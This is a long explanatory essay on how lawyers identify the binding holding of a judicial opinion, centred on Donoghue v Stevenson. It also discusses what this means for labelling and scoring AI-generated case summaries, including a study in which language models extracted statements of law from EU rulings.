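# Can an AI model learn which parts of a judicial opinion bind future cases?

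## What a court opinion contains and which parts bind

In common-law countries such as England, the United States, Australia and India, much of the law comes from judges rather than statutes. When a court settles a legal question while deciding a case, lower courts must usually settle it the same way in later cases. Lawyers call this the doctrine of precedent, or *stare decisis*. A binding precedent is a past decision that a later court must follow even if it disagrees.

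Only part of a judicial opinion binds future cases. A judge may take thirty pages to explain a decision, retelling the facts, reviewing older cases, answering the losing side and speculating about disputes that nobody has brought. Lawyers call the binding part the holding, and they have argued for more than a century about how to find it. The argument now matters to AI developers too, because lawyers use language models to summarise opinions and state what cases "held", and developers train and score those models against answers that somebody has marked as correct. Whoever marks the answers relies on some view of what a holding is, knowingly or not.

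### How a court decides a case

A lawsuit usually begins in a trial court, where a judge or jury hears the evidence and decides what happened. The loser can often appeal to a higher court, which seldom hears witnesses. There, several judges consider whether the lower court got the law right.

A court's decision has two parts that people treat as one in everyday speech. The judgment is the court's order on who wins, what they get, and who pays the costs. The opinion is the judges' written explanation of the order. English lawyers, however, call the whole document, including the reasons, a "judgment". The order binds the parties to the lawsuit, and later courts look to the opinion for law.

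In the US Supreme Court, one justice normally writes the majority opinion, which more than half of the justices join. A justice who accepts the result but has something to add, or reached it by different reasoning, may write a concurring opinion, and a justice who rejects the result may write a dissent. A dissent does not bind anyone, though it appears in the same document as the majority opinion and is often written just as confidently. In the House of Lords, the United Kingdom's highest court until 2009, each judge could deliver a separate speech, and often no single text set out the reasons of the court as a whole. Readers then had to work out which reasons the judges in the majority shared.

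### Which courts must follow which

In *Willers v Joyce*, Lord Neuberger (2016), the president of the UK Supreme Court, set out which English courts must follow which. He wrote that without such rules the law "becomes anarchic". Circuit judges must follow the High Court, the Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court, and the High Court and the Court of Appeal must likewise follow the courts above them. The Court of Appeal must also follow its own earlier decisions, with a few exceptions, such as when two of them conflict. High Court judges generally follow one another but have no strict duty to. The House of Lords treated its own decisions as binding on itself until 1966, when it announced that it would depart from them "when it appears right to do so".

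*Willers* concerned the difference between authority that binds and authority that only persuades. A High Court judge had to decide whether a person can sue over a malicious civil lawsuit, and two earlier decisions conflicted. The House of Lords had rejected such claims in 2000. More recently, the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, a London court that hears final appeals from some Commonwealth countries and British territories, had allowed one. Largely the same judges sat on both courts, so the newer decision was good evidence of where English law was heading. The High Court judge followed the older one anyway, and the Supreme Court agreed that she had to. The Privy Council is not a UK court, so its decisions have great weight in England but do not bind courts there unless its judges expressly direct that English courts should treat a ruling as English law.

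The United States has one hierarchy of federal courts and a separate one for each state. Federal trial judges must follow the appeals court for their region, every court must follow the US Supreme Court on federal law, and each state's highest court has final authority over that state's law. Whether a decision is binding therefore depends on which court is hearing the later case. For example, a ruling by the federal appeals court that covers Texas binds a federal trial judge in Houston but is only persuasive for one in Cleveland.

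### Donoghue v Stevenson

*Donoghue v. Stevenson*, decided by the House of Lords in 1932, is one of the most famous cases in the common law. May Donoghue alleged the following in her written claim. On the evening of 26 August 1928, she was in a café in Paisley, near Glasgow, with a friend, who ordered her ice cream and ginger beer. The ginger beer came in a dark, opaque glass bottle with a metal cap and the label of its manufacturer, David Stevenson. The café's owner poured some of it over the ice cream, and Donoghue drank part of the mixture. When the friend poured out the rest, a decomposed snail floated out of the bottle. Donoghue became ill. She claimed £500 from Stevenson, alleging that he left his bottles where snails could get at them and had no proper system for inspecting them.

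She had no contract with Stevenson or with the café, because her friend had bought the drink. Most lawyers of the time thought that a manufacturer owed no duty of care to anyone outside the contract, unless the article was dangerous in itself, like a loaded gun, or the manufacturer knew of the defect. Stevenson therefore argued that the claim should fail even if everything she alleged was true. The first judge disagreed and let the case proceed to a hearing of the evidence. The appeal judges of the Court of Session, Scotland's highest civil court, dismissed the claim. On 26 May 1932 the House of Lords, by three votes to two, restored the first judge's order and sent the case back to Scotland.

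The Lords heard the appeal before any evidence was given, so they had to assume that Donoghue's story was true, and it was never proved. *The Snail and the Ginger Beer* (2010), a lecture from the Incorporated Council of Law Reporting (ICLR), which publishes law reports for England and Wales, recounts what happened next. Stevenson died in November 1932, before the trial, and his executors settled for a sum that different accounts put at £100, £200 and £500. A senior judge, Lord Justice MacKinnon, nevertheless told law students in a wartime speech that a trial had taken place and had shown there was never a snail in the bottle. A Court of Appeal judge repeated the claim in 1954.

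In the best-remembered speech, Lord Atkin complained that English judges had sorted duties of care into categories (landlords, salesmen, owners of premises) without saying what the categories had in common. He thought some general idea must lie behind them, and he put it in terms of the biblical command to love one's neighbour. In law this becomes "you must not injure your neighbour", and one must take reasonable care to avoid acts or omissions that one can reasonably foresee are likely to injure a neighbour. He defined neighbours as "persons who are so closely and directly affected by my act" that I ought to have them in mind when I act. On its face, this neighbour principle applies to drivers, doctors, builders and almost anyone else.

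Thirteen pages later Lord Atkin stated the duty much more narrowly. He told the other judges that if they agreed with him, they would be "affirming the proposition" that a manufacturer owes the consumer a duty of reasonable care when three conditions are met: the manufacturer sells the products in a form that shows he means them to reach the consumer as they left him, nobody has a reasonable possibility of examining them on the way, and the manufacturer knows that carelessness in preparing them will result in injury to the consumer or the consumer's property.

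Two other judges voted with Lord Atkin, and neither repeated the neighbour principle. Lord Thankerton reasoned that Stevenson had brought himself into a direct relationship with the consumer by sealing an opaque bottle so that nobody could inspect or interfere with the contents. He added, "My conclusion rests upon the facts averred in this case." Lord Macmillan wrote that "the categories of negligence are never closed", which points towards a wide rule, but then said he would turn from generalities to the case at hand. There he found that people who make food and drink for the public to consume in the form in which they issue it owe a duty of care.

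The dissenters, Lord Buckmaster and Lord Tomlin, thought the duty could not be limited in this way. They reasoned that if a manufacturer owed it to a consumer of ginger beer, then the maker or repairer of any article owed it to everyone who lawfully used the article. Lord Buckmaster saw no reason why it would not extend to houses, asking, "If one step, why not fifty?" The two judges who denied that the duty existed therefore gave the widest account of what it would cover.

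### Holding, ratio and dictum

English and Commonwealth lawyers usually say *ratio decidendi* ("the reason for deciding"), or just ratio, where Americans say holding. The terms mean much the same thing, though some writers distinguish them. A nonbinding statement in an opinion is called a dictum (plural dicta). Later courts may find a dictum persuasive, especially one from an eminent judge, but they are free to reject it.

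These definitions describe what a holding does but not how to find one, which lawyers disagree about. Some look to the rule the court announced, and some only to what the result required. Others look to how later courts interpret the case, how the decision ranks competing reasons, or a range of acceptable readings.

The binding part of an opinion is sometimes easy to identify. In *Heaven v Pender* (1883), a ship painter was hurt when a defective rope gave way on staging that a dock owner had supplied. All three appeal judges found for the painter. One of them, Brett, said that people owe a duty of care to anyone their carelessness would obviously endanger. The other two declined to adopt such a broad principle and decided the case on the narrower ground that the dock owner had, in effect, invited the painter to work there. In 1905 the head of the Court of Appeal remarked that Brett's principle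 had not been a decision of the court.

Lord Atkin gave a different reason for discounting another of Brett's statements. In a railway case of the same year, Brett had again affirmed a duty to take care, but the court found that the defendant had not been careless. Lord Atkin wrote that the statement about duty was "not authoritative" because it made no difference to the outcome. This assumes that a statement of law binds only if it affects the outcome. Someone who thinks that a court's considered statements of law bind even when they don't affect the outcome would want to know more before discounting Brett's.

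Three pages after stating the neighbour principle, Lord Atkin warned that judges who state the law more widely than they need to may leave out something essential. He concluded that in cases about civil wrongs "the actual decision alone should carry authority", with dicta given their proper weight.

Judges on the same side can read one precedent differently. The Scottish judges who threw out Donoghue's claim were following their own decision of the previous year, *Mullen v Barr*, which concerned a mouse in a ginger beer bottle. Of the four judges in *Mullen*, two thought that the manufacturer owed the consumer no duty. The presiding judge rejected the claim because the consumer had not proved carelessness, and left the question of duty open. The fourth judge dissented, and felt free to dissent again in Donoghue's case because he thought *Mullen* had been decided on the failure of proof. In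 the House of Lords, Lord Thankerton wrote that the Scottish court had "held that the manufacturer owed no duty to the consumer". Lord Macmillan, who voted with him, wrote that the presiding judge had not given an opinion on duty, which would leave the "no duty" view with two votes out of four.

A later court can also accept that a precedent is binding and still decline to apply it because the new case differs in a material fact, meaning one that mattered to the result. This is called distinguishing. Lord Buckmaster joked about the difference between the mouse in *Mullen* and the snail in *Donoghue*, which was plainly not material, but the opportunity to inspect the product was. In 1898 the House of Lords had refused to hold a railway company liable to men injured by a faulty brake on a coal wagon, and in 1932 the House still had to follow its own decisions. Lord Atkin distinguished the 1898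 case because a second railway company had taken over the wagon before the accident and had ample opportunity to examine it, whereas nobody could have looked inside Stevenson's bottle.

### The text around the opinion

Published opinions often have headnotes above the text, which are short statements of points of law, usually written by a publisher's editor. US Supreme Court opinions also come with a syllabus, a longer summary prepared by an official called the Reporter of Decisions. Both look official but generally have no legal force. The standard notice on the US Supreme Court's *Table Information* page describes the syllabus as a convenience for the reader that "constitutes no part of the opinion of the Court".

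The notice on each new opinion cites *United States v. Detroit Timber & Lumber Co.* (1906). *Explaining the First Citation in Every Supreme Court Slip Opinion*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog mostly by law professors, explains the citation. In a property dispute, one side's lawyers had relied on the headnote to an earlier decision instead of the decision itself. The Court rebuked them, writing that a headnote "is not the work of the court, nor does it state its decision". A headnote gives the reporter's understanding, and this reporter had misread how far the earlier decision went.

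The Court also noted that some states had a different rule by statute. Lehman and Phelps, in a reference entry on "syllabus", named Ohio as an exception because the court there wrote its own syllabus, which counted as a statement of the law. British practice is closer to the federal American one. The press summary in the UK Supreme Court's *Willers v Joyce* (2016) ends with a note that it is not part of the reasons and that only the full judgment is authoritative.

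*Donoghue* shows how a headnote can go wrong without an obvious mistake. In the official Scottish report, the editor's headnote follows Lord Atkin's narrow proposition almost clause by clause, but changes his "products" to a "product intended for human consumption". A few pages earlier, Lord Atkin had said the same liability must extend to goods such as soap, ointment and cleaning fluid. His wording would therefore help a person burned by carelessly made soap, but the headnote's would not. The editor's version is closer to the speech of Lord Macmillan, who referred to food and drink, and it may be a fair reading of what three judges had in common.

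### Two faithful summaries of one case

A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. To make it good at summarising, developers typically train it on documents paired with human-written summaries, called reference summaries, so that it becomes more likely to produce similar text. They may then have people or another model compare several of its summaries of the same document, and adjust it further towards the preferred ones. Each stage needs a training label, which is the answer that developers treat as correct in training or in scoring.

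A widely used standard for summaries is textual faithfulness, which requires the source text to support every statement in the summary. A summary of *Donoghue* saying that Stevenson had carelessly let a snail into a bottle would fail, since the Lords only assumed that he had. Lord Justice MacKinnon's version would also fail. The standard is sensible, and a careful reader with the report at hand can often apply it sentence by sentence.

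Now take two summaries that both pass.

*Summary A: The House of Lords allowed a consumer's claim against a manufacturer to go to trial, Lord Atkin explaining that people must take reasonable care not to injure those whom they ought to foresee their conduct will closely and directly affect.*

*Summary B: The House of Lords allowed a consumer's claim against a manufacturer to go to trial, Lord Atkin explaining that a manufacturer owes reasonable care to the consumer of products that he means to arrive as they left him, with no reasonable possibility of inspection on the way, where he knows that carelessness will cause injury.*

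Lord Atkin wrote both things. A lawyer who asks what the case stands for, though, will take a different rule from each. Suppose that in 1933 a van driver sues a repairer whose careless work caused a wheel to come off. The repairer has manufactured nothing and sold nothing, so the rule in Summary B does not reach the claim, and an English trial judge would turn to *Earl v Lubbock* (1905), where the Court of Appeal had rejected a van driver's claim on very similar facts. If the rule in Summary A binds, the judge has to ask whether a repairer ought to have the driver in mind, and it is hard to see how the answer could be no. (Even then the driver might not win. Lord Atkin approved the result in *Earl v Lubbock*, because on his reading that claim had rested only on the repair contract.)

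The report of the case does not settle which summary gives the holding. Lord Atkin's phrase about "affirming the proposition" favours Summary B, as does his warning about wide statements. But Lord Thankerton wrote that he agreed "entirely" with Lord Atkin's discussion, which could mean that a second judge endorsed the neighbour principle. ICLR's speaker thinks Lord Thankerton was agreeing only with the treatment of the earlier English cases, and doubts that the neighbour principle was ever part of the ratio. But the speaker adds that people still talk about the case because of that principle, since later courts built the modern law of negligence on it.

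If either summary said "Lord Atkin holding" instead of "Lord Atkin explaining", it would make a claim about what later courts must do. Checking that claim against the report takes a theory of what binds as well as a careful reading. A developer whose reference summary resembles B will mark a model down for producing A, and a developer whose reference summary resembles A will mark it down for producing B, though both summaries as first written pass the same test of faithfulness.

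## The view that the rule the court states is what binds

On the simplest account, a court's holding is the rule it states. A court that settles a legal question usually states its answer in general terms, and on this view later courts must follow that statement much as they would follow a section of a statute.

Later writers often attach the view to Lord Halsbury, who as Lord Chancellor headed the English judiciary for most of the period from 1885 to 1905. They say he found the binding part of a case in the judge's own statement of the law, and contrast him with Arthur Goodhart, an Oxford professor who looked to the facts. Researchers have since tested the two positions against each other statistically. Halsbury's own remarks fit this reputation badly. In *Quinn v Leathem* (1901), in a passage that a later judge quotes in Alexi's *The law is not a logic but a code*, he said that every judgment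 "must be read as applicable to the particular facts proved", because judges do not intend their general expressions to set out the whole law. Someone could treat the judge's statement as binding and still take its scope from the facts, but this would make the view less simple.

### Why a stated rule should bind

The American legal philosophers Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin have made the fullest case for this view. Alexander began it in a 1989 article, *Constrained by Precedent*, which Capps (2026) still cites in *The Holistic Theory of Precedent* when describing the debate over which parts of a decision have authority. In *Judges as Rulemakers*, Alexander and Sherwin (2004) argue that judges who reasoned flawlessly would give an earlier decision only the weight it naturally carries in moral reasoning, for example because people had relied on it. Real judges make mistakes, and Alexander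 and Sherwin argue that they will make fewer if they treat the rules in earlier decisions as authoritative.

Suppose a rule about defective products will govern a hundred later disputes and give the wrong answer in eight of them, while judges who decided each dispute afresh would get fifteen wrong. The judges do better by following the rule, even though they will sometimes knowingly reach a bad result. A judge who departs from the rule whenever she is convinced it is wrong will not improve on this, because she is in effect deciding each dispute afresh and will get fifteen wrong.

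If the rule had given the wrong answer in twenty disputes, following it would have made things worse, so the argument works only if courts are reasonably good at making rules. Frederick Schauer, another legal theorist, doubted that they are, arguing that the need to resolve one concrete dispute biases judges when they write a rule for all the others. In a later essay of her own, also titled *Judges as Rulemakers*, Sherwin found his warnings "very persuasive" but thought his verdict on the common law might be too severe.

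Another argument for the view is that lower courts need guidance. Stevens (2020), in *Setting Precedents Without Making Norms?*, discusses a judge named Burke, whose court had allowed claims for emotional injury without making clear when they would succeed. It had not settled how close the claimant and the victim had to be, or how soon after the event the injury had to appear. Burke complained that trial courts would have to answer these questions, though his own court could avoid them. If his court had stated a rule, trial courts could have applied it.

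Rule theorists also appeal to fairness, since courts should treat like cases alike. This argument alone supports following precedent on any theory, because every theory has some account of which cases are alike. The rule theorist's advantage is that the court has already picked the similarities that matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* illustrates this with *Donoghue*. Stevenson's ginger beer was a beverage, a consumable, an article for human use, and a thing that could cause injury if made carelessly. The facts alone do not show which of these descriptions a later court should use, but the court's words can. Partly for this sort of reason, Alexander and Sherwin reject theories that have judges reason from the bare results of past cases, or from principles supposedly latent in them. Alexander (2011), in *Precedential Constraint, its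 Scope and Strength*, compared three models of precedent and concluded that only the rule model is coherent and actually constrains anyone.

Finally, judges write as if the view were true. American judges often begin sentences with "we hold that", which would be an odd phrase for a remark that later courts could ignore. Some courts have adopted a test close to this view. Tyler (2020), in *The Adjudicative Model of Precedent*, found that most American courts treat a statement as a holding only if the outcome depended on it, but that several state courts and one federal appeals court count any ruling that expressly resolves an issue in the case. On that broader test, Brett's statement about duty in the railway case would bind if duty was an issue and the court expressly ruled on it.

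### What a rule theorist takes from Donoghue

A rule theorist would naturally take Lord Atkin's narrow proposition about manufacturers as the holding. Its exact words matter, and because he wrote "products", the rule covers soap as well as ginger beer. The neighbour principle is also worded as a rule, but Lord Atkin offered it as the general idea behind the duties that courts had already recognised. A rule theorist can therefore treat it as a reason for the rule, not as part of the holding.

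Lord Macmillan stated his own rule in terms of food and drink, and without his vote the narrow proposition lacks a majority of the five judges. A strict rule theorist might therefore say that the case binds only as to food and drink. The neighbour principle had less support, because even if Lord Thankerton's "entirely" covered all of Lord Atkin's speech, only two judges had endorsed it.

On this view, an annotator creates the training label by marking the sentences in which the majority announces a rule, after checking that enough judges joined them. A model scores well if it picks out the same sentences or restates them without widening or narrowing the rule. For *Donoghue*, the developer would prefer the summary that gives the manufacturer's duty to the one that gives the neighbour principle.

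This view is attractive to anyone building a test, because a checker can find the sentence that states the rule and compare it with the model's answer. But "held" is a poor search term for finding that sentence, since opinions also use the word to describe what the lower court did, what earlier cases decided, and what the losing side says those cases decided.

### Training a model to find statements of law

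Grundler, Santin and colleagues tried something close to this with rulings of the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Automated Extraction of Judicial Interpretative Formulas in EU Case Law on VAT* (2025). National courts send the Court questions about what EU law means. Its answer binds in the case that prompted the question, but the Court also makes broad statements of law that it repeats from one judgment to the next. The researchers call these judicial interpretative formulas. They note that a formula, unlike a ratio, need not be necessary to the Court's conclusion, which makes their target closer to a rule theorist's holding than to a traditional English one.

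They collected 101 rulings on value added tax and labelled them paragraph by paragraph, using only the part in which the Court answers the question. A paragraph counted if it interpreted a rule or a general principle, drew a consequence from one, or decided that a fact fell under a rule or a legal concept. Two annotators drafted guidelines while labelling two rulings together, then refined them on nine more that they labelled separately and discussed. On two new rulings, their agreement was 0.96 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. One expert labelled another eight rulings.

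The researchers then asked three language models to label the eleven rulings from the drafting stage, using a prompt based on the guidelines. They scored each model by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged paragraphs that were formulas) with recall (the share of formulas that the model flagged). DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.81, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.79 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 0.73. DeepSeek flagged 98% of the formulas, but almost a third of the paragraphs it flagged were not formulas. The researchers still had it label the remaining 80 rulings, and trained smaller, cheaper models on the results.

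On the ten rulings held back for testing, the two best small models scored 0.76, averaged over formula and non-formula paragraphs, and DeepSeek scored 0.75. Random guessing scored 0.49. A much simpler classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.72, and the researchers suggest that particular words are important clues. They prefer a model that flags too much to one that flags too little, because a lawyer can discard an irrelevant paragraph but cannot know that a crucial one is missing. The wider project, POLINE, has built a pilot search tool around formulas that also covers the supreme courts of Italy, Sweden and Bulgaria.

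The scores are decent evidence that a model can learn to recognise a statement of law, and newer models would probably do better. They are much weaker evidence that it can find a holding. In the test rulings the experts marked 142 of 306 paragraphs, and lawyers would not call nearly half of a court's reasoning its holding. The high agreement was measured on only two rulings, labelled by the people who had developed the guidelines. They had to decide whether a paragraph interprets the law, which is easier than deciding which interpretation binds.

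The Court of Justice is also convenient to study because it issues one judgment, without dissents, in numbered paragraphs. An annotator who applied the same guidelines to *Donoghue* would mark the neighbour principle, the manufacturer's duty and Lord Macmillan's rule about food and drink, and would still have to choose among the three. The annotator would also need a further instruction to leave out Lord Buckmaster's dissent.

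### Rules that are too wide, and cases without a rule

Lord Atkin warned against stating the law more widely than a case requires. A court has heard argument about only one dispute and may not notice how its words will affect others. Alexander's reply, which Kozel quotes in an essay on precedent, is that "[a]ll rules resolve issues not before the court". Kozel adds, following the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, that a judge in a system of precedent has to decide the dispute in front of her by a general rule that will apply to future cases. The 1932 case was not about soap, but any rule about manufacturers would settle some claims about soap, since a rule that settled only May Donoghue's claim would hardly be a rule.

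This is a good answer to the objection that a stated rule goes beyond its case. It helps less when an opinion contains two general statements, one broader than the other, because both go beyond the case. The rule theorist then has to decide which one the court meant as its rule, and that may depend on tone, placement and a phrase like "affirming the proposition".

Some opinions do not state a rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, common-law judgments are discursive and very rarely identify their own ratio. Even when a court formulates one, later courts don't treat the exact wording as binding. When several judges write separately, they may not share any wording that could be treated as binding. A speech published by the UK Supreme Court (2012) lists identifying the ratio among the practical problems of precedent.

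The rule theorist can reply that statutes need interpretation too, since the law that lawyers derive from an act of parliament is not identical to its text. Legal systems have elaborate conventions for reading statutes and far fewer for reading cases, so rules from cases may be vaguer, but they can still be rules. This seems right as a defence of the theory, but it makes the annotated label less reliable. If the rule has to be worked out from the whole judgment, annotators must write the holding themselves instead of marking a passage, and two annotators may write different ones.

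### Whether distinguishing changes the rule

Distinguishing is harder for rule theorists to explain. A court that declines to apply a stated rule to facts outside it leaves the rule unchanged. But common-law courts also distinguish cases that fall clearly within the rule.

The Stanford entry uses the example of a dispute over trust property, which one person, the trustee, holds for the benefit of another. A trustee wrongfully gives some away, and the court rules that a recipient who (i) received trust property (ii) in breach of trust and (iii) paid nothing for it must give it back. In a later case all three conditions are present, but the recipient has also (iv) relied on the gift, perhaps by using it as security for a loan. The later court may narrow the rule so that a recipient in situation (i)–(iv) can keep the property, provided only that it retains the original three conditions and that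 its new ruling is consistent with the result of the first case, in which the recipient had not relied on the gift.

Alexander and other rule theorists think the later court has partly overruled the earlier one and should admit it. The rule used to be "return the property if (i), (ii) and (iii)", and now it is "return the property if (i), (ii) and (iii), unless (iv)".

Lawyers do not usually describe distinguishing as partial overruling. They tend to think that the first rule always had exceptions the first court did not mention, and law students spend much of their training learning to see them. The hierarchy of courts is a further difficulty. The English Court of Appeal could never overrule the House of Lords, but it could distinguish a House of Lords decision even when the new case fell within that decision's ratio. If distinguishing is partial overruling, lower courts have been partly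 overruling higher courts for as long as the doctrine has existed.

The House of Lords had a similar problem in *Donoghue*, where it had to deal with its own 1898 decision about the coal wagon but could not overrule it. If the 1898 rule was that a company owes no duty to strangers injured by its faulty equipment, then Lord Atkin narrowed it without the power to do so. A rule theorist would do better to say that the 1898 rule was never that broad, but this means reading the earlier decision in light of its facts, much as Halsbury recommended.

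Two theorists have proposed limits on distinguishing. Joseph Raz suggested that a later court may change the rule only in the way the earlier court would have if it had faced the new facts. Schauer proposed a presumption against distinguishing, so that a court would need a strong reason to depart from the rule. Either limit would make distinguishing look more like interpreting a statute. The Stanford entry's objection is that courts don't observe these limits. Judges sometimes ask what the earlier court would have done, but they also distinguish cases without asking, and they don't generally start from a presumption against distinguishing.

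Alexander and Sherwin can accept this evidence from practice, because they are arguing about how judges ought to treat precedent. On their account, a lower court that carves an exception into a binding rule is making the mistake that rules exist to prevent. They acknowledge that their model seems resistant to change, and they rely on courts with the power to overrule. Alexander concedes that there is no algorithm for deciding when to overrule, and sees this as part of a more general puzzle about why anyone should follow a rule that seems wrong in the case at hand. But the evidence does count against using their theory to label what existing cases hold, since a lawyer who reads a summary wants to know what a court will treat as binding.

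The dispute also affects how long a label stays correct. If distinguishing changes the rule, "a recipient who has not paid must return the property" accurately stated the first trust case's holding until the second court ruled. If most lawyers are right, the statement was incomplete from the start, and an annotator could not have found the missing part in the first opinion.

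## The view that only what the result required is binding

Lord Atkin discounted Brett's statement about duty in the railway case because the outcome did not depend on it. Many lawyers would apply the same reasoning to every opinion. On their view, courts make law only as a by-product of settling disputes, so the binding part of an opinion is whatever the court needed to reach its result. The rest is dictum, however firmly the judge wrote it. Tyler found that most American courts use a test of this kind, but it is hard to define what a court "needed."

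### Why the result should set the limit

One argument for the view is that courts have authority to make law only by deciding cases. Leval (2006), a federal appeals judge, made this argument about the American federal courts in *Judging Under the Constitution*. The US Constitution empowers them to decide "Cases" and "Controversies", and gives the power to legislate to Congress. Courts do make law, but in Leval's account only because the doctrine of precedent obliges them to decide later cases consistently with earlier ones. He imagined his court publishing a set of rules for securities lawsuits when it had no dispute before it. Nobody would think the rules binding. He saw no meaningful difference between that and the court deciding a real securities dispute, then adding the same rules to the end of its opinion.

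Abramowicz and Stearns (2005) point out in *Defining Dicta* that courts outside the American federal system also have to separate holdings from dicta. An English lawyer could make a similar argument without a written constitution, by saying that Parliament legislates and judges decide disputes. As Alexander says, any rule settles more than the dispute in front of the court, so neither version shows that a court may never do this, and the argument is about how much more it may settle.

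Leval also argued that judges take less care over points that don't affect the result. The parties have no reason to argue those points, so the court may hear nothing useful about them. The court often has no concrete facts to test the rule against, and nobody can appeal a dictum. When one judge circulates a draft, the others check the outcome and the reasoning behind it, but in Leval's experience they pay little attention to the rest. The US Supreme Court similarly said in *Cohens v. Virginia* (1821) that judges carefully investigate the question before them but seldom work out how their other remarks would affect other cases.

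The evidence that courts think more carefully about points that affect the result is mostly Judge Leval's own testimony, and he reported a counterexample from a colleague. In 1981 Judge Newman went well beyond the case before him to set out how trial judges should handle notes from a jury. Many trial judges told him they were glad of it. Leval, then a trial judge, followed the procedure for years and thought it admirable. He objected only that the opinion presented good advice as if it were binding. A court can therefore think hard about a point even when it makes no difference to the result. It can also be careless about a point that does, for instance because the losing side conceded it. Abramowicz and Stearns reject careful consideration as a test because it would let a court make law on any subject by writing about it thoroughly.

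### Reversing the proposition

The classic test comes from the American law professor Eugene Wambaugh, in his handbook *The Study of Cases* (2nd ed., 1894). Wambaugh thought even a beginner could use the test. The student writes down the proposition of law that the case supposedly establishes, inserts a word that reverses its meaning, and asks whether the court could have reached the same decision if it had believed the reversed version. If it could, the case is not a precedent for the proposition.

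The test works well on Brett's remark about duty, because the railway company would have won either way. *Donoghue* is harder, because there are two ways to reverse a general rule. The reverse of "manufacturers owe consumers a duty of care" could be "manufacturers never owe consumers a duty" or "manufacturers do not always owe consumers a duty". If the student uses "never", Donoghue would have lost, so Lord Atkin's proposition about manufacturers passes the test. But the neighbour principle passes too, because if nobody ever owed a duty to a neighbour, Stevenson would not have owed one to Donoghue.

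If the student uses "not always" instead, Lord Atkin's proposition fails, because the House of Lords could have accepted that some manufacturers owe nothing to consumers and still decided for Donoghue on Lord Macmillan's ground that makers of food and drink owe a duty. The neighbour principle fails too. So does Lord Macmillan's rule, because the House could have confined the duty to drinks in sealed, opaque bottles. Very little survives beyond the result that, on these facts, this manufacturer owed this consumer a duty. Wambaugh's wording does not settle which reversal to use, though asking whether the court "could" have decided the same way seems to favour "not always".

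Abramowicz and Stearns reach a similar conclusion from *Hopwood v. Texas* (1996), in which three federal appeals judges struck down a law school's race-conscious admissions programme. Two of them ruled that a university may not use race to promote diversity at all, while the third would have struck the programme down on a narrower ground. The narrower ground would have produced the same result, so the broad ruling was unnecessary, but Abramowicz and Stearns think it was unquestionably the court's holding. If only strictly necessary rulings were binding, a law professor could deprive a unanimous opinion of its force by publishing a narrower argument for the same outcome.

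A proposition can also be necessary to a result without being binding. A court sometimes rules on the substance of a claim without considering whether the claimant was entitled to sue. The ruling logically requires that the claimant was entitled to sue, but the US Supreme Court does not treat its own silence on such a point as a precedent. Wambaugh allowed for something like this when he added that a case is a precedent only for propositions that were, at least unconsciously, in the court's mind.

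### Joining the material facts to the result

In the method Goodhart published in 1930, a reader finds the facts that the judge treated as material and joins them to the result. The holding is that the same result follows whenever those facts are present. Goodhart presumes that facts of person, time, place, kind and amount are immaterial and that other facts are material, unless the judge said otherwise.

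Under Goodhart's method, the claimant's identity, the date, the town of Paisley, the sum of £500 and the type of drink in *Donoghue* are all immaterial. The material facts are that a manufacturer carelessly sent out a product in a sealed container that nobody could inspect before it reached the consumer, and that the product injured a consumer. The snail's presence was never proved, but the method takes the facts as the judge saw them. Combined with the result, these facts give something close to Lord Atkin's narrow proposition. The neighbour principle is excluded because it is not a fact. Whether the rule also covers soap depends on how generally a reader describes the facts, which became a standard objection to the method.

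Brian Simpson, a legal historian, objected that the method relies on what it is supposed to replace, because a fact is material only in light of some legal principle. The opaque bottle mattered because the judges thought the chance of inspection was relevant to duty, and a reader knows this from what they wrote about the law. Goodhart denied that finding the material facts was the same as accepting the judge's statement of the rule, and added that no method could remove all uncertainty. Professor Lücke, writing in the *Bond Law Review* in 1989, thought Goodhart's theory the best explanation of the ratio so far, but found both "material" and "facts" ambiguous. He proposed that "material" should mean important for justifying the decision. This makes the theory more plausible but concedes much of Simpson's point, since a reader must then study the court's reasoning to find out which facts were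 important to the justification.

### The steps the judge treated as necessary

Rupert Cross, an Oxford law professor, defined a ratio as any rule of law that the judge expressly or impliedly treated as a necessary step in reaching the conclusion, given the line of reasoning the judge adopted. His book is still in regular use. Leggatt (2024), a UK Supreme Court judge, mentioned in his lecture *Precedent in English Law* that a party had quoted it in an appeal he had heard the week before.

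The formula avoids much of the trouble with Wambaugh's test because the reader doesn't have to consider every other way the court might have reached its result. Only the judge's actual reasoning matters, and a broad rule can be a necessary step in that reasoning even if a narrower rule would have led to the same result.

On Cross's formula, Lord Atkin's ratio in *Donoghue* is probably the manufacturer's duty. His phrase about "affirming the proposition" supports this reading, though someone could read the neighbour principle as a step towards his conclusion. The formula also produces a separate ratio for each judge. Lord Macmillan's necessary step was a rule about food and drink, so a reader has to combine the speeches, and the formula includes no method for doing so.

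Abramowicz and Stearns object to tests that depend on what the judge considered necessary, because asking what a judge intended is unlikely to clarify which parts of an opinion bind. A reader can usually answer this objection by pointing to words in the opinion such as "it follows that" or "I need not decide". Where an opinion contains no such evidence, the objection seems right.

### When a court gives two reasons

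Courts often give more than one reason for a decision, which creates a well-known problem for strict necessity. Let *J* be the judgment, and suppose the court accepts two grounds, *A* and *B*, each of which is enough to support it:

- *A* → *J*
- *B* → *J*

When a court gives two grounds for a judgment and either alone would support it, this view implies that neither ground binds future cases. If the first ground were false, the second would still support the judgment, so the first was not necessary. The same reasoning shows that the second was not necessary either.

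The statement "*A* or *B*" does pass the test, because if both grounds are false the judgment loses its support. So strict necessity leaves the case with a holding of sorts, but the court never stated it and it gives little guidance. Each later court can reject whichever ground it dislikes and explain the old case by the other. The precedent only prevents a court from rejecting both.

If the majority in *Donoghue* had added that contaminated ginger beer came within the old exception for things dangerous in themselves, the decision for Donoghue would have been stronger. On the strict test, however, the new rule about manufacturers would not have been binding, because the result would not have required it.

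In *United States v. Johnson* (2001), a federal appeals case, Judge Tashima defined a holding as what was necessary to the decision. Judge Kozinski replied that if a court gives two sufficient grounds, this definition makes both of them dicta. He reinterpreted "necessarily" to mean only that the court had undeniably decided the issue. Abramowicz and Stearns say this keeps the word but drops the requirement that the ruling be needed for the result. A court could then make binding law on any issue it chose to decide, as long as it did not do so casually.

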